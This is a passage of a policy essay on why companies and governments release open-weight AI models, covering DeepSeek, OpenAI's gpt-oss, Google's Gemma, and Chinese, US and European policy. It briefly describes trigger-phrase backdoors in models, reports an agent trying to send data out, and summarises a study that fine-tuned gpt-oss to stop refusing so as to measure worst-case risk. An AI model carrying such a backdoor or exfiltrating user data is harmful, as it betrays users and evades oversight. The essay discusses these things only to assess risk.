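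Ten of the nearly 300 contributors to V4, or about one in thirty, are former employees, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. That is a small loss for a company whose staff are so sought after, although the count leaves out anyone who quit before working on V4. At least five key researchers have left since mid-2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Tencent also publishes open models. Because researchers can now do open work at several Chinese companies, openness gives DeepSeek less of an advantage in competing for them.

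DeepSeek also differs from its competitors in ways that have nothing to do with open weights:

- Most employees go home between six and seven in the evening, while labindex puts the working week at OpenAI, Google and ByteDance at 70 to 80 hours.
- Researchers can choose what to work on for about half their time, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.
- Anyone with an idea can use the company's chips without asking permission, at least as Liang described it in 2024.
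- Until 2025 DeepSeek hired almost nobody with experience, preferring new graduates, who have the most to gain from a first well-known paper.

Any of these could explain why people stay. A closed company could offer all of them except, perhaps, the well-known paper.

Money matters too, and Liang evidently did not think that respect alone would keep his team together. When Z.ai and another competitor, MiniMax, listed on the stock market, DeepSeek's employees began to ask what their own stock options were worth, since the company had never had a valuation. Labindex reports that Liang then set out to establish one, which the funding round did. Investors in the round reportedly also had to agree not to poach DeepSeek's researchers or fund companies that they leave to start. If so, the condition binds Tencent, which had hired a core author of DeepSeek's first language model only months before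 it invested.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot argued in March 2024 that closed development has the advantage. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him as saying that it "enjoys concentrations of talent and capital". A company that sells access to a leading model can spend the income on the salaries and chips that researchers want. Two years of open Llama releases do not seem to have given Meta the team it wanted, since it brought in Alexandr Wang to lead a new one.

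Openness probably helps DeepSeek most in recruiting young researchers who want to be known for their work, and least in recruiting established ones whom any company would pay well. For a company deciding whether to release its weights, this recruiting advantage looks useful, but not enough reason to give up large sales.

### Trust as a way into foreign markets

Running an open model locally keeps the customer's data away from the developer, as Brookings points out, and this matters especially to Chinese developers. An American hospital might never send patient records to a server in Beijing, but it could run Z.ai's GLM or Moonshot's Kimi on its own machines, or rent either model from an American cloud company. If it rents the model, it has to trust the cloud company with its data, but not the Chinese developer.

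Open weights also let sceptics test a model for themselves. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has discussed with ChinaTalk how keen Chinese AI companies are to win over well-known figures in Silicon Valley. Praise from an American engineer who has run the model independently should persuade other Americans more than the developer's own test results.

But running a model locally protects data only if the rest of the system is secure. A model running as an agent can open files and use the internet, so it may try to send information out. Cohere reported that a Qwen model did try this. Kotasthane and colleagues expect foreign customers to distrust agents from Chinese developers, because agents need passwords and act on the user's behalf.

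Nor does a download guarantee that the model behaves well. If its developer trained it to avoid certain political subjects, it will avoid them on an American server too. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular phrase. Nobody can reliably find such a flaw by inspecting billions of weights, and testers would probably miss it unless they happened to try the phrase. But the customer's copy will stay the same, so any fault found can be studied and perhaps corrected, whereas the provider of a closed model may change it at any time.

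Fortune (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using Kimi K3 for much of his daily work within days of its launch. He said it seemed "snappier" than Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so he was apparently using Moonshot's own service. His choice shows that some Americans will use a Chinese company's hosted model if it is good and cheap, but it is little evidence of what a bank or hospital would accept.

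A developer may also earn nothing from users who trust its weights. When R1 came out, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. Under the MIT licence, those that run the models on their own machines owe DeepSeek nothing, and ChinaTalk concludes that its paying business customers must be buying API access. Abroad, the customers who most value a local copy often trust DeepSeek least, and they are the least likely to buy anything else from it. Moonshot's licence partly solves this problem, because an American cloud company that sells K3 to wary customers has to share the revenue with Moonshot.

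## Why did OpenAI release open weights in 2025?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It risked losing sales by doing so, because it already sold access to some of the strongest models in the world. Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, it also had no need to make a name for itself. But although OpenAI led in closed models, it was far behind in open ones because it had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019.

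### From GPT-2 to a closed GPT-3

RedMonk recalls that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of spam and offensive output. By the time of GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI also had something to sell. According to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, it kept GPT-3 closed, gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to it, and then released commercial products such as Codex, which powered GitHub's coding assistant. It still published some models outside its main business, such as Whisper, a speech-to-text model.

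On 1 October 2022, long before DeepSeek became famous, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board to propose an open language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the court case *Musk v. Altman*. Altman wanted to act before Stability AI, a start-up known for open models, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

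If OpenAI gives away a model as good as GPT-3, a start-up that has just spent its investors' money to reach that level has little to sell. OpenAI loses little as long as its customers are paying for something better. The email is good evidence of what Altman thought in 2022, because he wrote it to his board, not the public. But OpenAI didn't carry out the plan, and by 2025 it was too late to keep DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot from getting funded.

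On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 shook the industry, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that some of his colleagues disagreed and it was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025). He also admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune, 2025).

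### What OpenAI hoped to gain

OpenAI gave three main reasons for the release. The first was that some customers wanted to run models themselves. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said in spring 2025 that start-ups and developers had asked for models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use without giving up control of their data (Willison, 2025). Before the launch, OpenAI tried gpt-oss with early partners such as the telecoms company Orange. A customer whose rules forbid sending data to OpenAI would not have bought access to a closed model anyway, so OpenAI loses no sale by offering an open one.

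OpenAI also wanted to keep developers who might otherwise build on someone else's model. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling the open models "complementary" to its other products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the models work with the same programming interface as its paid ones, and recommends the paid ones to developers who need images or built-in tools. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reports that the open models can pass difficult questions on to AI models in the cloud. A developer can therefore start with gpt-oss and later pay OpenAI for harder work.

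An example with invented numbers shows why DeepSeek's success made releasing open weights more attractive to OpenAI. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt gpt-oss. Without it, 900 would have used a free Chinese model and 100 would have bought access from OpenAI, earning it a profit of $50,000 each. The release therefore costs OpenAI $5 million in lost profit, which it recovers if 100 of the other 900 become equally profitable customers. If the free alternatives were poor and 500 of the companies would have paid OpenAI, the release would cost $25 million, and OpenAI would have to win over all of the other 500 to break even.

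The third reason was American influence. OpenAI wrote that open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails", meaning the technology that others build on. Altman later told reporters that without the release, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this "loomed large" in the decision, though it wasn't the only factor (NDTV). This motive is hard to separate from the commercial one, because a developer who builds on Qwen may also become Alibaba's customer. The argument also appeals to the US government, which wants American open models for its own reasons.

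Competition probably explains the timing better than customer demand. Banks and hospitals already wanted control of their data before 2025, but by 2025 they could get strong reasoning models from China for free. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reports that OpenAI would not commit to a schedule for further open models, which makes the release look more like a response to a particular threat than a new policy.

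### What OpenAI gave away and what it kept

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, performed close to o4-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's two latest closed reasoning models, but mostly worse than o3, the larger one. On Thursday of the same week, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model (Gordon, 2025, *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*). Customers could now download a model about as good as o4-mini, but they still had to pay for OpenAI's best model.

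OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini on competition mathematics and health questions. The weaknesses are clearer in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, average over 14 languages | 81.3% | 85.2% |
| General knowledge in Yoruba | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| Questions about people answered wrongly | 49.1% | 36.1% |
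| Resisting a user who tries to override the operator's instructions | 78.0% | 91.7% |

OpenAI says the factual errors occur because smaller models know less, and that web search reduces them. The last row matters to companies that build public chatbots, because users will try to override the chatbot's instructions. The open models also work only with text, while most of OpenAI's recent models could handle images or sound too.

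OpenAI released the weights of both models but kept some of its research private, including its training data and the details of its methods. Both models are mixtures of experts, a design already common in open models, in which only part of the network works on each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion at a time, which keeps the cost of running it low. Before the launch, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components so that competitors would learn nothing about its best ones.

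The computing cost was small too. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, or 2% of the $200 million estimate cited earlier. Altman called the models "the result of billions of dollars of research", which may be fair, but OpenAI had paid for that research mainly to build its closed models.

Under the break-even formula, OpenAI had little income to lose by releasing gpt-oss. The company's best customers wanted a stronger model, and those who wanted a cheaper one had free alternatives. OpenAI declined to publish ordinary test comparisons with Chinese open models, so its launch figures don't show whether gpt-oss was ahead of them, or by how much.

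### The worst-case study

OpenAI also had to decide whether the release was safe. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so testing the finished model isn't enough to rule out a "High" rating.

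In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for the answers the trainer wants. When they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell close to zero. They also trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 computer-security puzzles.

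They compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 once, by a single point, and otherwise scored lower. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and no version did better than o3. No model managed to break into a simulated network without hints.

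The results supported the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below High, so the danger was limited in absolute terms. The study also found little marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to that from models people can already download. Alibaba and Moonshot had released new models during the study, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance on the open models available.

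A small lead over the best free model thus makes a release look cheaper and safer. But a developer that considers only marginal risk can miss how small increases add up. If each of ten releases raises the best open score by two points, none looks significant, but together they raise it by 20. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

The result is open to some doubt because the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, though outsiders checked the method. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the Chinese models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But their training data were limited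 and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They could also try only the methods of 2025, and people will still be able to apply newer methods to the weights in 2030.

The study is a good argument for releasing gpt-oss, but a much weaker one for releasing a model similarly far behind OpenAI's best today. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new flagship had reached "Critical", a level above High, in cybersecurity. A model slightly weaker than the flagship could still be well above High.

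### Has OpenAI released anything since?

OpenAI published another pair of open models in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to check messages against a safety policy that the user writes. They are useful to companies that moderate content but are not a new generation of general-purpose models. OpenAI's release list for July to early November 2026 includes several new GPT models but no open-weight models.

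The best open models are now far better than gpt-oss. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Kimi K3 generally does better than GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model much newer than o4-mini, in Moonshot's own tests. But K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which was never meant to compete with models of that size. The closer rivals to gpt-oss-120b are models that fit on a single data-centre chip, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. These came out a year later, so they are probably better at most tasks, though gpt-oss may still be cheaper to run than some of them.

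OpenAI still finds gpt-oss useful. In August 2026 it used the larger gpt-oss model to measure the speed of Jalapeño, a chip it designed for inference (OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). An open model suits this purpose because other chip makers can run the same model and compare results.

OpenAI's public position on open weights is now mixed. TechRadar reports that the company signed the July 2026 letter against restricting them. But after K3 appeared, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Ball may not have been speaking for the company, and the two positions are compatible anyway. A company that sells access to the strongest models can accept small open models, including its own, but a free model as good as its best would threaten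 most of its income.

### Google's Gemma

Google, another leader in closed models, also gives away smaller models called Gemma, which it distills from Gemini, the family it sells access to. RedMonk describes Gemma as small enough to run on local hardware, and thinks Google, like Alibaba, develops models partly to bring customers to its cloud. Google's advertising profits can cover the cost.

Distillation suits a leading company well because it lets the company decide how much of its best model's ability to pass on. Google can make Gemma good enough to attract developers and still leave them a reason to pay for Gemini. But Google can't control how good other companies' free models will be. If a Chinese model of the same size is much better, few developers will use Gemma, and Google will have to release something closer to Gemini or accept that developers will build on the Chinese model.

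## What do governments gain from open models made at home?

OpenAI cited American influence as one reason for releasing gpt-oss, and China's leaders praise open source in their most prominent speeches on AI. Governments want several things from open models, and these aims are easy to confuse.

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term soft power for a country's ability to get what it wants by attracting others rather than threatening or paying them. Technical dependence doesn't require attraction. A company that dislikes a foreign country may still use its technology because switching would cost too much. A government may also want its ministries, banks and army to be able to run AI even if every foreign supplier cuts them off, an ability officials often call sovereignty.

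*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports, for example, that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. If Singaporeans think better of China as a result, China has gained soft power. If their engineers would lose months of work by changing to another model, Singapore depends on Qwen. But Singapore holds the weights, so Alibaba can't switch the model off. Open weights therefore create a weaker dependence than an API does, though users may still need the developer for the next version.

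### Why a country may gain when the company loses

A government has reason to want some releases that the developer would not choose. In the break-even formula, B includes only the developer's own extra profit. A government can also count the profits of other domestic companies, such as those that sell chips or cloud computing. And it can ignore what domestic customers would have paid for access, since that money stays in the country either way.

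Suppose a model leads the best free one by 5 points, so its developer would earn $500 million a year by selling access and $300 million by opening it. The developer keeps it closed. Now suppose half of the $500 million would come from abroad, and an open release would also earn other domestic companies $100 million a year. With an open release, the country would give up $250 million of foreign income and gain $400 million, the developer's $300 million plus the other companies' $100 million. The country would be $150 million a year better off, but the developer would be $200 million worse off. To get the release, a government would have to pay the developer at least $200 million a year or order it to publish the model.

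Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that China's gains could spread widely. AI needs electricity, and China controls more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing, so free Chinese models might help sell Chinese solar panels as well as servers. This is possible, but each step in the argument adds doubt. For example, a data centre in Kenya that runs Qwen may use Nvidia chips and grid power.

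### What China offers other countries

China's support for open AI is older than today's language models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 AI plan, where it meant sharing technology in general. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry and public services. The plan gives priority to open-source AI and includes a promise to help Global South countries strengthen their own AI capabilities.

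On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. At the conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai.

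Cheung and Wang compare the new organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago. The bank offers members loans, and the new organisation mainly offers access to models. A bank can refuse a loan, but China can't use published weights to reward its friends, because anyone can already download Qwen or Kimi, including countries that haven't joined. China could reserve other things for members, such as training, computing power and engineers who help adapt a model.

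It is hard to tell how much goodwill this has earned. Webster writes only that people who build on Chinese technology "might look more kindly on China in general". Chinese state media treat the companies' releases as a national success. When an American bill to promote open models advanced in September 2026, Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) described the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" in Washington. But free models can harm a country's image. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China blame a Chinese hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, for breaches at several large South Korean banks.

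### Do technical standards travel with models?

Some Chinese scholars hope open models will spread China's standards as well as earn goodwill. In a June 2026 article translated by Cheung and Wang, the law professor Zhang Huibin and a co-author argue that countries which accept Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it is more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Luong (2026) warns of the same influence in *Two Loops*, a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. If programmers everywhere start from Chinese models, Luong writes, China could shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders.

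A model does keep some traits wherever it is used, including any training to avoid certain political subjects. Engineering ideas also spread, and Luong credits DeepSeek with making very large mixture-of-experts designs popular among open models. But an idea that anyone can copy gives its source little power over others. For example, OpenAI used a mixture of experts in gpt-oss without any obligation to DeepSeek.

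This kind of influence seems limited because the common programs for running models work with many developers' models. A user can replace Qwen with Meta's Muse Glimmer and keep most of the surrounding software. It is even easier to use a model without adopting its home country's laws, since Singapore can run Qwen under its own rules. Zhang's claim is a forecast, and Cheung and Wang give no case of a country adopting Chinese rules because it used a Chinese model.

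Chips may be a better way to make a standard last. If Chinese models run especially well on Huawei's chips, a foreign ministry might buy the servers and the model as a package. Replacing servers costs far more than downloading another model. However, Huawei first has to make enough chips to meet demand in China.

### The two loops

Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two cycles, one among programmers and one in factories.

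In the digital loop, a company publishes a model, other people adapt it, and their improvements become the starting point for the next one. ByteDance and DeepSeek have each made a model by adapting one of Alibaba's instead of training from scratch. ByteDance fine-tuned its model to caption videos, and it became popular. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on the answers of its own R1, and said the result could beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

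In the physical loop, a factory trains a small open model to spot faults on its production line. The factory's cameras then record more examples, which improve the model, so the factory can use it for more tasks. Luong describes a plant in Guangdong where AI trained on camera data cut the rate of equipment repairs by 20% and saved over one million yuan ($140,000) a year. Such a model doesn't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls hardly affect it. The argument fits what Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to achieve AGI.

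The digital loop clearly exists, but it isn't confined to China. American start-ups adapt Qwen too, and DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama. China gains an advantage only if its companies use one another's releases faster than foreign companies do.

The physical loop depends less on open weights than it seems to. When a factory runs a model on its own machines, its data stay there, and Alibaba gets none of them unless the factory shares them. Luong acknowledges that China's data law restricts some sharing, and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as calling the country's good data "fragmented and scattered". The government has tried to help by setting up a national data registry and letting companies count data as an asset in their accounts. Factories can also use models from other countries. A plant in Guangdong could probably inspect parts with Google's Gemma, and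 one in Stuttgart could use Alibaba's Qwen. China's advantage comes mostly from having so many factories, but home-made models protect the country if foreign developers stop releasing theirs.

Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or had to adapt to a lack of chips.

### Does a chip shortage explain China's openness?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to one popular explanation, Chinese developers therefore lack the computers to serve everyone who wants their models, so they publish the weights and let others do it. The available figures do show a large gap:

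| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI infrastructure, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion, or up to $98 billion |
| Calculations used to train a leading model, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) |
| Total computing power, as Liang Wenfeng put it | 100% | 5% |

The first two rows come from Luong, and the third from Cheung and Wang. Based on the spending figures, China's share is between 11% and 28%. The lower estimate is from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the companies Luong lists for it do not include ByteDance. The higher estimate is from Bank of America. Liang's 5% comes from the leaked investor transcript, which he has not confirmed. It could still be consistent with the spending figures, because Chinese companies get less computing power for their money. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.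 Kotasthane and colleagues put a Huawei chip at about 60% of an Nvidia H100 for inference, so Liang presumably meant a newer Nvidia chip.

A developer that is short of chips would give up less by publishing, because the shortage limits N, the number of uses it can sell. In the earlier illustration, with 100 million possible uses and a B of $300 million, the break-even lead was 3 points. If the developer has enough chips for only 50 million uses, each point of lead earns it at most $50 million, and the break-even lead rises to 6 points. It could recover some of the loss by charging more to the customers who need the model most, so the actual break-even lead would be between 3 and 6 points.

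Kotasthane and colleagues accept that serving models is harder for China than training them. A company can collect enough chips for one training run over several months, but it needs more chips as it gains users, and serving a popular model may take ten to a hundred times as many computers as training it. They still reject the explanation because Chinese clouds have had capacity to spare, and Alibaba, which has the most, releases the most models. They add that older chips are good enough for inference, and that Meta published Llama without facing export controls.

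Their evidence of spare capacity is weaker than it looks. Luong reports that data centres in some subsidised regions were only 20–30% full, but that figure dates from July 2025, before coding agents multiplied demand. Some of these data centres are in remote provinces such as Gansu and may lack the chips or connections that Moonshot needs. Kotasthane and colleagues also mention pressure on Chinese cloud providers to raise their prices, which would be odd if those providers had idle chips.

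The comparison with Alibaba also changes if we look at the largest models instead of the number of models. Alibaba has released many small models, but it kept its Max models closed until August 2026 and closed them again in November. ByteDance, which also has large resources, keeps its Doubao models closed. Moonshot and DeepSeek have far less computing power and publish their largest models. A chip shortage would produce roughly this pattern, since the largest models take the most chips to serve. But we would also expect it if start-ups need fame more than large companies do, so the pattern alone can't show that a shortage is the cause.

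A shortage alone doesn't explain why a developer would publish its weights, since it could instead let cloud companies run a closed model under contract, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. A Chinese developer could try this too, but American customers may distrust a closed Chinese model even on Amazon's servers, and the US government could block the contract. Publishing the weights largely avoids these problems. The shortage is therefore probably a real reason for openness at Moonshot, which had to turn away subscribers after K3 came out, and a minor one at Alibaba.

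Chinese chipmakers also gain from public weights. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software that programmers have used for years, and its rivals need to make popular models run just as smoothly on their own chips. A chipmaker has to negotiate with the developer of a closed model before it can adapt its chips, but its engineers can start work on an open model the day it is released. Liang told investors that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" CUDA's advantage, although production was still too low. Nvidia's engineers can study the same weights, but they gain less because popular models already run smoothly on Nvidia's chips. Beijing would value this benefit more than the developer does. It is not a strong reason to insist on open releases, because the government could also press Alibaba to share a closed model privately with Huawei.

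### Does Beijing decide what companies release?

In their November report, the House committees describe the release of open weights as "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by government money and favourable policies. They note that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who want to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making the technology hard to switch away from. They argue that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers bear heavy losses.

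The order of events suggests a smaller role for the state:

| Date | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | AI plan encourages open-source platforms |
| 2023 | Alibaba releases Qwen-7B; open Chinese models come to outnumber closed ones | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | |
| July 2025 | Moonshot publishes K2 and Z.ai GLM-4.5 | |
| August 2025 | | "AI+" plan supports open-source AI |
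| July 2026 | Moonshot publishes K3 | Xi calls for openness; 29 countries found the new organisation |
| November 2026 | Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed | |

The 2017 plan shows that officials liked open source early on, but its language was too general to guide a company's decision about a particular model. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the government chose to support open models after seeing how well the world received R1. Z.ai gives a commercial reason for its own change. Zixuan Li, its director of product, told an interviewer that the company had learned from R1 that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn money from API sales.

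State funding is easier to document than state orders. Kotasthane and colleagues put China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, and report that provinces offer vouchers for 20–50% of the cloud costs of training a model. Luong adds that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. This support draws on what economists call financial repression. The government makes it hard for households to move their savings abroad, so the money stays in state-dominated banks, which can lend it cheaply to favoured industries.

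Most of this support doesn't depend on openness. A voucher that pays half the cost of a training run is worth the same whether the developer publishes the model or sells access to it. But subsidies can still lead to open releases, even if no official asks for them. They help explain why China has so many models (more than 800 were registered with its internet regulator by early 2026). With so many competitors, few developers can build a large lead over the best free model, so they have little to lose by giving theirs away.

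DeepSeek shows how little of a developer's funding can come directly from the state. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for R1. In DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, after V4, a state AI fund reportedly supplied only about 2% of the money.

Moonshot and DeepSeek had their own reasons to publish weights, so a better test of state control is a company that would rather not. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. If Beijing had been giving the orders, they would have had little to argue about. Four months after Xi's speech, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, with no known penalty. Alibaba may have been following the government's wishes, since the Ministry of Commerce had been discussing limits on the most advanced models with it that summer.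 In that case, the government's strategy would not be simply to spread Chinese models as widely as possible.

The House committees have good evidence that the Chinese state supports open models and hopes to gain influence from them, but weaker evidence that it planned the releases to make foreigners dependent. Official documents and academic articles show what some people in China want, and most of the important releases have good commercial explanations. Beijing's strongest power over releases is to forbid them. As Webster notes, it could have stopped DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, so it evidently thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

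### The American search for an alternative

The US government began to promote open models in earnest after DeepSeek's success. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House left developers to decide whether to publish weights, but told federal agencies to create good conditions for open models. Luong reports that the plan also proposed national marketplaces for computing power, to give smaller developers an alternative to the clusters that large AI companies control.

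Political pressure for American open models grew in the summer of 2026. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that the world would judge American leadership by the strength of its open ecosystem, "not by one frontier AI model". *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to support low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more open-source AI at home was key to countering China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

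The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the most specific proposal. It was introduced in the House on 27 August as H.R. 10152 (Policy Soup's *H.R. 10152* (2026)), and a subcommittee passed it five days later. According to the sponsor's press release (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026)), the Commerce Department would have to look for barriers to using American open models, work with developers to remove them, and publish comparisons with models from "foreign adversaries" on cost, performance and security. Only models from US persons would count as "qualified open models", so France's Mistral would presumably get no help.

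In November the House committees went further and called for an American open-weight AI initiative. They had asked whether American companies were being forced to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026)). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the initiative among the report's 12 recommendations, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

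The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is reasonable for hidden security flaws, and the committees are right that an adapted and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower. But the comparison exaggerates how much power a Chinese developer has over its users. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb's copy would keep working while its engineers tested a replacement. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months, which is expensive but much easier than rebuilding a telephone network.

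Comparisons and advice from the Commerce Department would probably help people find American models, but they would not make companies release better ones. To do that, the government would have to change developers' financial incentives. In the earlier illustration, a developer with a 1-point lead already gains by publishing and needs no subsidy. One with a 5-point lead would need $200 million a year, and one with a 10-point lead $700 million. A subsidy is therefore most cost-effective for followers such as Nvidia or Meta, and would be a very expensive way to get the best models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

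An American open model would help Chinese companies too. Many of them started by building on Llama, and Luong reports that this was partly why Meta moved towards closed models. The loss to the United States would be small today if the American model were no better than Kimi, which Chinese developers can already download. It would be much larger if Congress got a world-leading open model.

### Europe's wish to rely on itself

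European governments talk less about winning influence abroad than about the danger of relying on others. Zhang and a co-author describe this danger from a Chinese point of view, but it applies equally to a ministry in Paris. If the ministry uses a foreign closed model, its data leave the country, its experts can't inspect the system, and the provider can cut it off. They argue that a closed model from a domestic company solves the first two problems but not the third. The worry about being cut off makes more sense in a country that can't give orders to its suppliers than in China, where Alibaba would be unlikely to refuse to serve the army.

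The European Commission tried to turn the concern into purchases with its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which encourages a "buy European" approach to AI, especially for public bodies, with a focus on open-source systems. Purchases matter because a developer earns nothing from a free download. If a ministry pays Mistral to install an open model and train it on government documents, Mistral gains income that does not depend on keeping the weights secret, which raises B in the break-even formula.

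A government can run any open-weight model on its own computers, wherever the model was made. A French ministry could download Kimi K3 and run it in its own building, and Moonshot could neither read the ministry's files nor switch the model off. But if the developer is European, its staff can explain how they trained the model, and the ministry may find it easier to trust that nobody hid a flaw in it. Having a European developer also keeps people in Europe who could build the next model if American and Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

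Mistral could provide this without publishing its weights, by giving the ministry a private copy under a contract. Publication helps the many smaller users who would never negotiate a contract, such as a town council or a university hospital, and it protects all of them if Mistral fails or a foreign company buys it.

Open models also provide only part of what Europe would need to be self-reliant. Mistral still depends on Nvidia's chips and on money from Microsoft and Samsung. A ministry that runs a Mistral model on its own servers doesn't have to worry that Washington will order someone to turn it off, but when those servers wear out, their replacements will probably need American chips.

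## Has open release achieved what its makers wanted?

Developers and governments hoped that open models would attract many users, force rivals to charge less, become hard to replace and win influence abroad. The models have plenty of users, but there is much less evidence of the other three outcomes.

### How widely people use open models

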